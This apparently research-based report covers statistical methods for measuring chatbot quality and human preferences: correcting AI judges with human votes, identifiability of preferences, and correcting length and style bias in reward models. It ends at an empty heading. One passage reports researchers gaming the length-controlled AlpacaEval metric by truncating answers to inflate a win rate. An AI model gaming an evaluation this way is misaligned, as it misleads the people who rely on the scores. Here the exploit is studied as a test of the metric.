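Most tests use data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the much smaller Llama-3-8B agreed with people on 62.9% of comparisons. Both models disagree with people on more than a quarter of comparisons, so for two evenly matched chatbots the plain correction would do worse than the human votes alone.

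The tuned correction saves labels, but not many. Zhou and colleagues measured the average saving across pairs of chatbots with at least 100 human votes. They also fine-tuned two small reward models on existing votes, leaving out votes on each chatbot they evaluated.

| AI judge | Labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Labels saved, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
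| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |

Fine-tuning nearly tripled Skywork's saving on Chatbot Arena, and the smaller model, GRM-2B, overtook GPT-4 there. Fine-tuning is a good use for old preference data because the random sample corrects any bias the reward model learns from that data.

Agreement rates can mislead about the likely saving. Xu and Sun estimated the win rate of GPT-4-1106-Preview, which people preferred in about 76% of its comparisons. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 72.05% of these, but a program that always picked GPT-4-1106-Preview would have agreed on about 76%. The correlation between GPT-5.2's judgments and people's was only 0.18, which implies a saving of about 3%, and the tuned correction did bring only a marginal improvement.

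Xu and Sun did better by using only some of the AI judge's verdicts. They trained a classifier to predict from the text whether GPT-5.2 and people would agree, and used the verdicts only where it predicted agreement. They applied the same filter to comparisons with and without human labels, which keeps the correction unbiased. Their method had lower error than the other methods in every setting, with 100 to 500 human labels. However, training the classifier also takes human labels, which a developer should include in the cost.

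Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other chatbots. For each pair of chatbots, they used human votes on a random 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the AI judge. In three of the six combinations of opponent and judge, 90% intervals based on the AI judge's verdicts alone never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. Two methods that used the human votes to correct the AI verdicts were both reliable. Average interval widths were 0.27–0.30 for the tuned version of the correction and 0.35–0.44 for the plain version.

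Chen and colleagues didn't report intervals from the human votes alone. The standard formula gives widths of roughly 0.23 to 0.26 for 41 to 49 votes, so the AI judges may have added nothing at this sample size.

The results are better in some other tasks. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding judgments from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human labels cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about the same as using 48 human labels alone. Adding 3,000 AI-judged queries worked nearly as well as adding 60,000. In a live shopping search engine, the method picked the best of three versions with 100 human labels, and an experiment on customers confirmed the ranking. The AI judge's uncorrected scores couldn't separate the versions because they were too high for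 all three.

Newer AI judges may agree with people more often, but disagreement among people limits the gain. If people split 75–25 on every comparison, an AI judge that always picks the majority's favorite still disagrees with a quarter of individual votes. When two chatbots are evenly matched overall, the judge's correlation with those votes is 0.5, so it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 25%.

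### Reusing old human labels

The correction works because the human labels come from a random sample of the comparisons in question. The AI judge's average error can change when the chatbots change, so a sample reused from an earlier evaluation may give the wrong correction.

An older method from medical testing, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, seems to allow reuse. The developer estimates how often the AI judge recognizes a win for A (q₁) and a win for B (q₀). If the AI judge picks A at rate p, the corrected win rate is

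(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this remains valid when the true win rate changes, as long as q₀ and q₁ don't. The same change in win rate can bias the plain correction.

The drawback is low precision. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the method's intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, making them nearly useless for a number between 0 and 1. If q₀ and q₁ are equal and the contest is even, the formula of Lee and colleagues implies that an AI judge must be right about 85% of the time to beat human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, and none met the formula's condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

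The error rates may also differ from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.09 for one model's biology answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one model's error rates for both could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

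*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes a more ambitious kind of reuse, a method that scores a new chatbot without any human votes on it. The method learns the AI judges' biases from votes on older chatbots and assumes those biases carry over to the new one. A fresh random sample doesn't need that assumption, and even a small one would help test it.

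### When the human labels are noisy

The correction treats the human labels as correct, but contractors make mistakes. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, July 2026) extends the correction to projects in which experts review some of the contractors' labels, by applying it twice.

Suppose the AI judge again picks A in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. Contractors label a random 2,000 of these, on which the AI judge picks A in 60% and the contractors in 54%. Experts then review a random 200 of those 2,000, on which the contractors picked A in 55% and the experts pick A in 50%. The first correction subtracts six points, giving 54%, and the second subtracts five, giving a final estimate of 49%, so using only the contractors' labels to correct the AI judge would have produced the wrong winner.

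In simulations, Chew and Williams treated the majority vote of two labelers as the truth. The resulting 95% intervals never contained the true regression slope, because both labelers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items. The double correction was reliable and had 10–17% less error than using the expert labels alone, provided the ordinary labels helped predict the experts' verdicts. The gain almost disappeared when the ordinary labels were very noisy and expert reviews were scarce.

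The experts must also review some cases on which the labelers agree. Many projects send experts only the disagreements, so the experts never see the cases where both labelers made the same mistake.

### Averages, reward models and biased labels

The correction fixes averages much more easily than it fixes a reward model. In the first example, each of the 400 sampled comparisons has a weight of 25. If the AI judge picks A and the person picks B, the corrected label is 1 + 25 × (0 − 1), or −24. If the judge picks B and the person picks A, it is 25. Over thousands of comparisons, these labels average out to the right win rate, but they make no sense as descriptions of single comparisons.

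These labels give the correct Bradley-Terry loss on average over random samples, because the loss is linear in the label, but training on them is risky. For a comparison labeled −24, the loss falls without limit as A's score drops further below B's. A large neural network that can adjust this one pair without affecting the others could therefore drive the scores to extremes.

A ranking of chatbots is easier to correct, since it has only one score per chatbot and each score draws on many comparisons. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, extended the tuned correction to Bradley-Terry scores on websites that choose each pair of chatbots based on earlier votes. They weight each vote by the inverse of the known chance of choosing that pair. Without this weighting, pairs that appear often would have too much influence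 whenever the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit exactly. The method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic tests. Sargent and colleagues also proved that some random sampling of human votes must continue unless the AI judge is perfect.

A developer can still use corrected averages to improve training. For example, design-based supervised learning can estimate the effect of a response's length on people's choices as a regression coefficient. But each effect or group needs enough labels of its own.

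The correction also inherits every bias in the labels it treats as true. If the screen adds five points to A's win rate, the corrected figure is 53% when it should be 48%. Chew and Williams's method likewise inherits any bias the experts have.

But a developer who needs fewer labels can spend more on each one. At $0.50 each, 10,000 ordinary judgments cost $5,000. For $4,000, the developer could instead buy 400 judgments at $10 each, which would be enough to give people more time, vary the order of the responses and repeat some questions. The AI judge would cover the remaining comparisons.

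## What existing preference data can and cannot reveal

Correcting an AI judge requires new human labels, but a developer that already has millions of comparisons would rather use those. Whether it can depends on identification, which means that unlimited data of the same kind would determine what the developer wants to know. If identification holds, a better estimator can substitute for more data. If it fails, at least two accounts of what people want predict exactly the same data, and no estimator can distinguish between them without a further assumption.

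Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyzed several common kinds of feedback, including comparisons, and noted that many reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data is infinite. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as a constant added to every score for a prompt, but some matters because assistants trained on the different scores would act differently.

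Preference data can be harmfully ambiguous because of confounding, missing overlap or unknown errors by the judges. Collecting new data can fix confounding and missing overlap, but it only partly fixes unknown errors.

### Judges who write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each comparison like a medical treatment and the judge's choice like its outcome. The developer wants to know what people would choose if it gave them any particular comparison, but it sees only their choices on the comparisons they happened to get. Three conditions together are enough to close this gap:

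- The recorded choice is the one the judge would make if assigned that comparison.
- No hidden factor affects both what a judge sees and what the judge prefers. A violation of this condition is confounding.
- Every comparison has some chance of appearing.

The recorded win rate then equals the rate the developer would get by assigning the comparison to people at random. In the Bradley-Terry model, the data also determine the difference in scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that weaker conditions can be enough, particularly when the data come from several environments.

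The example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like jargon in the answers, violates the condition on hidden factors. Experts might make up 20% of users but write 80% of the niche medical prompts, with each user judging the answers to their own prompts.

| | Pick the answer with jargon | Share of judges on niche prompts | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 80% | 20% |
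| Other users | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Resulting win rate for jargon | | 70% | 40% |

In the data, the answer with jargon is 0.85 points ahead, but it would be 0.41 points behind if prompts were randomly assigned to users. Collecting ten times as many comparisons in the same way would only confirm the 70% figure. That figure correctly describes the people who ask such questions now, but it misleads a developer who wants to know how other users would react to the same answers.

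A developer who had recorded each user's expertise could estimate the 80% and the 30% separately and weight them to match any audience. Random assignment gives the 40% even if no one knows that expertise matters, but judges then have to guess what the asker wanted.

To measure the damage done by confounding, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the public Anthropic dataset, in which one group of judges rated helpfulness and another rated harmlessness, each on different kinds of prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels for which response in each pair would be preferred under the other criterion. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary the share of training examples in which the kind of prompt matched the judge's criterion, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (the original data).

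Three reward models were each trained on 30,000 comparisons at each level and given the judge's criterion. The plain model took the criterion as one more input. The two-headed model learned one description of the text and scored it separately for each criterion. The third model added a penalty whenever the criterion could be predicted from its description of the text. The table gives accuracy on mismatched pairs, such as an ordinary request for help judged for harmlessness.

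| Training examples that match | Plain | Two heads | Two heads and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The second row supports refining estimators. With 80% of examples matching, the best model was more accurate than the plain model was with no confounding. But when every example matched, the refinements stopped helping, and all three models did little better than guessing. Replacing a tenth of those matched examples with mismatched ones raised the best model's accuracy by 5.4 points.

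Testing the reward model on held-out data from the same source would have missed the problem, because such a test measures accuracy only on matched pairs. On those pairs, the best model's accuracy rose from 66.3% without confounding to 68.4% with complete confounding.

The experiment was easier than real life in one respect, because the models were given each judge's criterion. Developers rarely know what a user was trying to achieve. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices or inferring their aims from their history.

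### When features always appear together

All three models failed on the original Anthropic data because it contained no mismatched pairs and so lacked overlap. Strictly speaking, no text dataset has overlap, since almost every response is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require overlap in features such as length, tone and accuracy, rather than in the texts themselves. A reward model can generalize to new texts if the features capture everything that influences the choice and every combination of them has some chance of appearing.

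Suppose that in every comparison one response is one step better and one step longer than the other, and judges pick that response 75% of the time. The reward model gives some points for each step of quality and some for each step of length. These two values must add up to 1.10 to match the judges' choices, but every split of that total fits the data equally well.

| Points for quality | Points for length | Longer, better response wins | Shorter, better response wins |
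|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 25% |
| 2.10 | −1.00 | 75% | 96% |

All four versions fit every comparison equally well. They differ only on responses that are both shorter and better, which never appear in the data. An assistant trained on the third version would pad its answers, and one trained on the fourth would make them too short.

In real data, differences in length and quality vary in size, so one response might be much longer than another but only slightly better. A fitted formula would then produce a single estimate of how much each matters, even if the longer response was always the better one. That estimate would depend on the assumption that the effects of length and quality are linear and add together, including for combinations nobody has judged. Comparing two equally good responses of different lengths would directly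 test whether people prefer length itself.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) traces the problem to the fact that a choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information, so the reward model can credit any feature that correlates with the preferred option. The paper's remedy is to collect the judge's reason as well. A judge who writes "more accurate" rules out the third row of the table, provided that is the true reason.

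Features usually overlap a little, so the problem is how much data it takes to separate their effects. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took a public dataset of chatbot responses rated for truthfulness and instruction following. They generated choices from a known formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters, then trained reward models on 15,000 comparisons at each of several levels of correlation between the two features.

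Most of the information about the weights comes from conflicting pairs, in which one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If the differences in truthfulness and instruction following are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs, by the formula | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
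|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get without manipulation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical difficulty, not a failure of identification, so unlimited data would overcome it. At a correlation of 0.9, however, a developer needs about three and a half times as many comparisons as with no correlation to get the same number of conflicting pairs.

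### Responses that rarely reach the screen

Zhang and colleagues found that the usual way of producing candidate responses gives poor overlap. Their study, which led to a dataset called Community Alignment, began with a survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in a local language and chose among four responses.

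One response was a default answer from the model Llama. The researchers picked the other three by hand to cover the two ends and the middle of a scale of values. Most prompts used either a scale from traditional to secular values or one from security to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores for each person. In every country, people's averages centered near the middle, and a substantial share of people fell in each of the four corners formed by the two scales.

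GPT-4o then placed the answers of 21 language models on the same scales. In English, nearly all of the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Choosing words more randomly didn't reliably produce more variety in values. The tendency towards secular, self-expressive values was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned towards tradition and security in Hindi.

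In the study's best-known result, the models' responses matched only 41% of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues calculated this by taking the lowest score of any model on each scale and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. This method favors the models, because one unusual model extends the range for all of them. But the figure does not mean that people would reject 59% of the answers.

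Two other features of the calculation may exaggerate the mismatch. Each person's position rests on about 14 choices across the two scales, so some of the spread among people is due to chance. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the Llama response, even though in those choices people accepted what a model offers by default. Chance alone would not explain why people's positions center on the middle of the scales while the models' positions do not.

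Zhang and colleagues tested whether a better training method could make up for uniform candidate responses. They took the prompts from PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues had examined for inconsistency, and prepared three sets of responses: independent samples from one Llama model, the original responses from 21 models, and responses that the Llama model wrote four at a time when instructed to make them "represent diverse values". They call the last method negatively correlated sampling because having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

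GPT-4o picked the response in each set that best fitted a target value, such as tradition. The researchers then tried four ways to move an assistant towards that value: showing it ten examples in its prompt, training it to imitate the chosen responses, and following that imitation training with either DPO or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o also judged how often the adapted assistant expressed the value more than the original did. The table shows results for the larger of two assistants, averaged over the four target values, where 50% means no change.

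| Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Imitation | 50.8% | 54.6% | 68.7% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 54.5% | 56.6% | 79.5% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 52.7% | 54.8% | 71.5% |

The choice of candidates mattered more than the choice of method. The weakest method with varied candidates beat the strongest method with independent ones, and a single model prompted for variety was more useful than 21 models sampled separately. Varied candidates gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of value, method and assistant. The exception was the smaller assistant with examples in its prompt and security as the target value. Ordinary candidates were sometimes useful, since training on them with DPO moved the smaller assistant towards self-expression with a win rate of up to 67.6%.

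No people took part in these training tests; GPT-4o labeled every dataset and judged every result. Using GPT-4o throughout isolates the effect of the candidates, but it doesn't show that users would like the resulting assistants. The judge agreed with hand labels about 86% of the time on the traditional-secular scale and 78% on the other. The instruction asked for diverse values, which is what the test measured. A developer worried about another kind of variety, such as how much detail people want, might need a different instruction.

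Varied sampling is essential when models never write a traditional answer to a prompt on their own, but mainly saves money when they sometimes do. Varied sampling raised the share of candidate sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, so independent sampling would need four times as many sets to show judges as many of these answers. Zhang and colleagues then used varied candidates to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it easier to tell a divided public from an undecided one.

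### What more experiments can settle

Random assignment and varied candidates show what people choose. To infer what people value, a developer also has to know how values lead to choices. Most theory on this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior over a series of steps.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separated two kinds of ambiguity about the goals of an agent that always acts in its own best interest. Representational ambiguity concerns only the units, as when all rewards double or rise by the same amount, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental ambiguity arises because the agent may behave the same way in one environment under two different sets of goals.

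In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also place a smaller value on square y and pass through it when doing so doesn't lengthen its route. Moving the walls distinguishes between these explanations. In another maze, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows how much less it values y.

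Amin and Singh proved that a researcher who can design any environment needs only a few to learn how much an agent values each outcome. The researcher first offers the agent choices between pairs of outcomes and keeps the winners until only the best outcome remains, then finds the worst in the same way. Next, the agent chooses between each remaining outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst. The researcher adjusts the odds after each choice, halving the uncertainty about that outcome's value each time. Because the agent can make many of these choices within one environment, about 27 environments would be enough to value 1,000 outcomes to within a hundredth of the full range.

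Real researchers have less freedom, but choosing each maze based on earlier results still worked when Amin and Singh could only place walls in a simulated 10-by-10 maze. With a single maze, even the best standard method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points, when the most valuable square was worth 10.

This is good evidence for redesign, but the proof assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. A developer who applied the result to someone who picks the longer response out of habit would wrongly conclude that the person values length.

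### Values and mistakes in the same behavior

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop the assumption that people choose perfectly. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. They imagine an observer who already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so no further observation could help.

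Even this observer can't work out what the person values, because any reward function fits the behavior when combined with a suitable planner. For example, the planner might ignore values and always produce the actions the observer saw. When many theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether simplicity would help here. They measured it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together.

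A judge who always picks the longer of two responses might value accuracy and mistake length for thoroughness. That is a sensible explanation, and the table lists four rival explanations.

| What the judge values | How the judge chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | By a fixed habit that ignores values |
| Making exactly the choices the judge makes | Perfectly |
| Avoiding exactly those choices | As badly as possible |
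| Inaccuracy | By aiming for the opposite of what the judge values, while mistaking length for thoroughness |

Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior. The first three rivals contain almost nothing else, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth reverses both parts of the sensible explanation. The reversals cancel, so the behavior is the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

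Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the first three, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to specify which choices count as mistakes, and cultures and individuals disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable programming language, since their measure of simplicity depends on the language used. The argument about reversal needs that assumption but not the conjecture.

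The same ambiguity affects the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B 75% of the time, A may be worth 1.10 points more than B to judges who tend to choose the option they value more, or 1.10 points less to judges who tend to choose the option they value less. Reversing the sign of every score and the judges' assumed tendency leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, whichever pairs the developer shows.

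Milder versions of the problem are common, even though nobody seriously believes that judges aim for bad answers. Suppose a developer randomly varies length and finds that an extra paragraph adds 0.5 points. The experiment has removed the confounding and supplied the overlap, so the 0.5 is a sound estimate of how the extra paragraph affects choices. But that effect could reflect either a real wish for detail or a mistaken impression of effort. The developer should keep the 0.5 points in the first case and subtract them in the second.

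### How exact a model of error must be

Any model of human error that a developer adopts will be partly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, points out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. The practical question is therefore how much error in the model the inference can tolerate.

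Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that the harm done by a wrong model of human behavior depends on the kind of error. Under the standard noisy models, misjudging how noisy people are does not change how the inferred reward ranks courses of action. But an error in estimating how much people discount the future, or how actions lead to results, can ruin the inference, however small the error is. The distance between the true and the inferred reward can then reach at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all courses of action identically.

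The trouble with discounting comes from rewards and penalties that cancel. Suppose the analyst assumes that a reward loses 2% of its value with each step of delay. A bonus of 98 points now and a penalty of 100 points at the next step then cancel exactly, so under the analyst's model the pair would never affect behavior, and the data can't rule it out. If the person really discounts by 1% per step, the penalty is equivalent to losing 99 points now, so the person loses one point overall. If both amounts were a million times larger, the loss would be a million points, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

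The result describes the worst case, and few people's values contain enormous rewards and penalties that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided the analyst doesn't also exclude the true one. They criticize the more reassuring theorem of Hong and colleagues because its smoothness condition may not hold in typical cases. But they also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behavior could cause large errors and a more accurate one reduced them.

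The results on discounting and consequences matter most for assistants that carry out long tasks. When a judge compares two complete answers to one prompt, there may be no later steps to discount, so the result on noise is more relevant. If a developer misjudges the noise by the same factor everywhere, all the score gaps grow or shrink in proportion and the ranking stays the same. Training can still change the assistant too much or too little, because the amount of change depends on the size of the gaps relative to β.

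### Modest assumptions about human error

Changing the question can show that judges are making errors without showing which answer is right. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes this point about an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between responses to a disease outbreak. Every option had the same expected result, 200 people living and 400 dying, but choices varied dramatically with the wording. The paper accepts the finding but notes that it gives no direct evidence of what the participants preferred, or of how much they would lose by choosing differently.

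Choices made under two opposite framings can at least set limits on how many people prefer an option. Suppose 70% of people choose a savings plan when it is the default and 40% choose it when it isn't. If each default pushes people only towards itself, the share who would choose the plan without any push lies between 40% and 70%. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) shows that the choices alone can't narrow this range. Response times may help, because people tend to decide faster when they are further from indifference. But using them still requires an assumption about how the defaults distort choices, for example that they do so equally in opposite directions.

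Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about values and planning will allow enough data to settle the rest. People routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A developer could use the same ones. Assuming that people usually choose correctly when one answer is obviously better would already rule out the reversed scores.

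Economists have had some success with this strategy. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) studies people who overlook some of their options, so their choices don't directly show what they prefer. It shows that a model of limited attention, combined with variation in the options' attributes, identifies what makes people better off. It also describes a related approach in which the analyst knows that some choices are sound and uses them to interpret noisy ones. A chatbot developer could likewise treat slow, well-informed judgments as sound and use them to interpret hurried ones.

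Developers have to assume more about some features than others. Hardly anyone values a response for appearing first, so any effect of order is almost certainly an error. If A wins 75% of the time when it appears first and 55% when it appears second, the score gaps are 1.10 and 0.20. Assuming that order adds the same amount to whichever response comes first, the true gap is the average, 0.65, which corresponds to a win rate of about 66%. Correcting for length requires a stronger assumption, because some people want longer answers to some questions.

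## Correcting length and style bias after collection

Researchers have tried harder to remove length bias from existing preference data than almost any other bias, partly because length is easy to measure. Some add a length term to the model of people's choices. Others penalize length in the reward model, fine-tune the reward model on rewritten examples, or edit its internal features.

### How a mild preference grows in training

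Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the early measurements in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three datasets, used each model for RLHF, and counted tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The win rates below come from language models that stood in for human judges.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Human judges | Upvotes on a technical forum | Prompts asking a model for good and bad answers |
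| Longer response wins in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before RLHF | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer after RLHF | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Same, with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

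The labels favored longer answers only mildly, but the reward models favored them strongly. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the small number of comparisons where a reward model gave the two responses clearly different scores. On most pairs, the scores were nearly the same. When they differed clearly, the longer response usually scored higher, including in most of the cases where the model ranked the pair wrongly. RLHF then trained the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, so its WebGPT answers became more than twice as long, although the labels had favored the longer answer in only 56% of comparisons.

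In the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, and the win rates hardly changed. The stand-in judges may also have favored longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than the formula did, but those answers won only 48% of the time.

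Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only measure the length bias more precisely, so Singhal and colleagues tried discarding comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often. This worked on Stack, where the assistant's answers shrank to 148 tokens and the judges preferred them to those from standard RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores stopped correlating with length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

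### A length term in the comparison model

An analyst can also keep all the data and estimate how much length contributed to each choice. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They wanted to know what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long, so they fitted

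P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψγ)

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra word has a smaller effect than the one before. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ, which may affect the two models differently. To get the corrected win rate, the analyst drops the length term and averages σ(θ + ψγ) over the instructions.

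LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to human votes on Chatbot Arena, the website that LMSYS then ran. It added four style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold text)

Each style term is the difference between the two answers' values on a style feature, divided by the sum of those values and put on a common scale. A 20-token gap therefore counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

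Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and its answers are always one unit longer on this scale but otherwise similar in style. The log odds of 60% are 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%, so the regression attributes six of A's ten points above an even split to length. On the real leaderboard, the correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

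The subtraction is right only if nothing valuable comes with the extra words. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis is observational and gave the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning. If 0.1 of the 0.249 reflects better content, A's corrected win rate should be 56%, not 54%. The regression can't identify that share, for the same reason as in the earlier example where quality and length always rise together. Each style feature's coefficient also depends on which other features are in the model. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS left length out, but only 0.031 when it included length. LMSYS hoped to settle such questions with randomized trials.

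Dubois and colleagues tested their correction by asking models to be concise or detailed. The GPT-4 version that served as the baseline had a raw win rate of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It narrowed the range less for other models. Claude 2.1's went from 15 points to 12, perhaps because concise answers do leave things out.

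The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, with the correlation across 38 models rising from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase fell just short of conventional statistical significance. The better agreement is evidence that GPT-4 Turbo favored length more than people do, but LMSYS later found that Arena's voters favor it too.

A developer can also exploit this kind of correction. Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the very poor results to the answers' short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

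### Penalties and separate length scores

Corrections to a leaderboard leave the reward model unchanged. The simplest way to change the reward itself is to subtract a fixed amount for each character, commonly 0.001 points, so a response loses one point for every 1,000 characters. ODIN instead trains the reward model to give two scores, one for length and one for quality.

Both methods assume the bias is linear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first fitted a flexible curve to the relation between length and reward. The reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then leveled off or dipped slightly, so a fixed penalty per token that suits short answers would penalize long ones too much. They then trained the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. The table shows accuracy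 on held-out choices from Anthropic's public dataset for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward model | All pairs | People chose the longer response | People chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Fixed penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

With Gemma2-9B as the base model instead, the uncorrected version was 47.6% accurate when people chose the shorter response, which is worse than guessing. The fitted curve raised its accuracy to 66.4%.

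Zhao and colleagues count the narrower gap as success. They point out that a model could reach 100% accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer response by always picking the longer one, without understanding anything. However, equal accuracy on both kinds of pair is the right target only if people don't care about length. If they often want more detail, even the best possible predictor will be more accurate when they choose the longer response. Zhao and colleagues themselves note that people tend to rate thorough explanations highly and sometimes explicitly ask for long answers.

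### Rewritten examples

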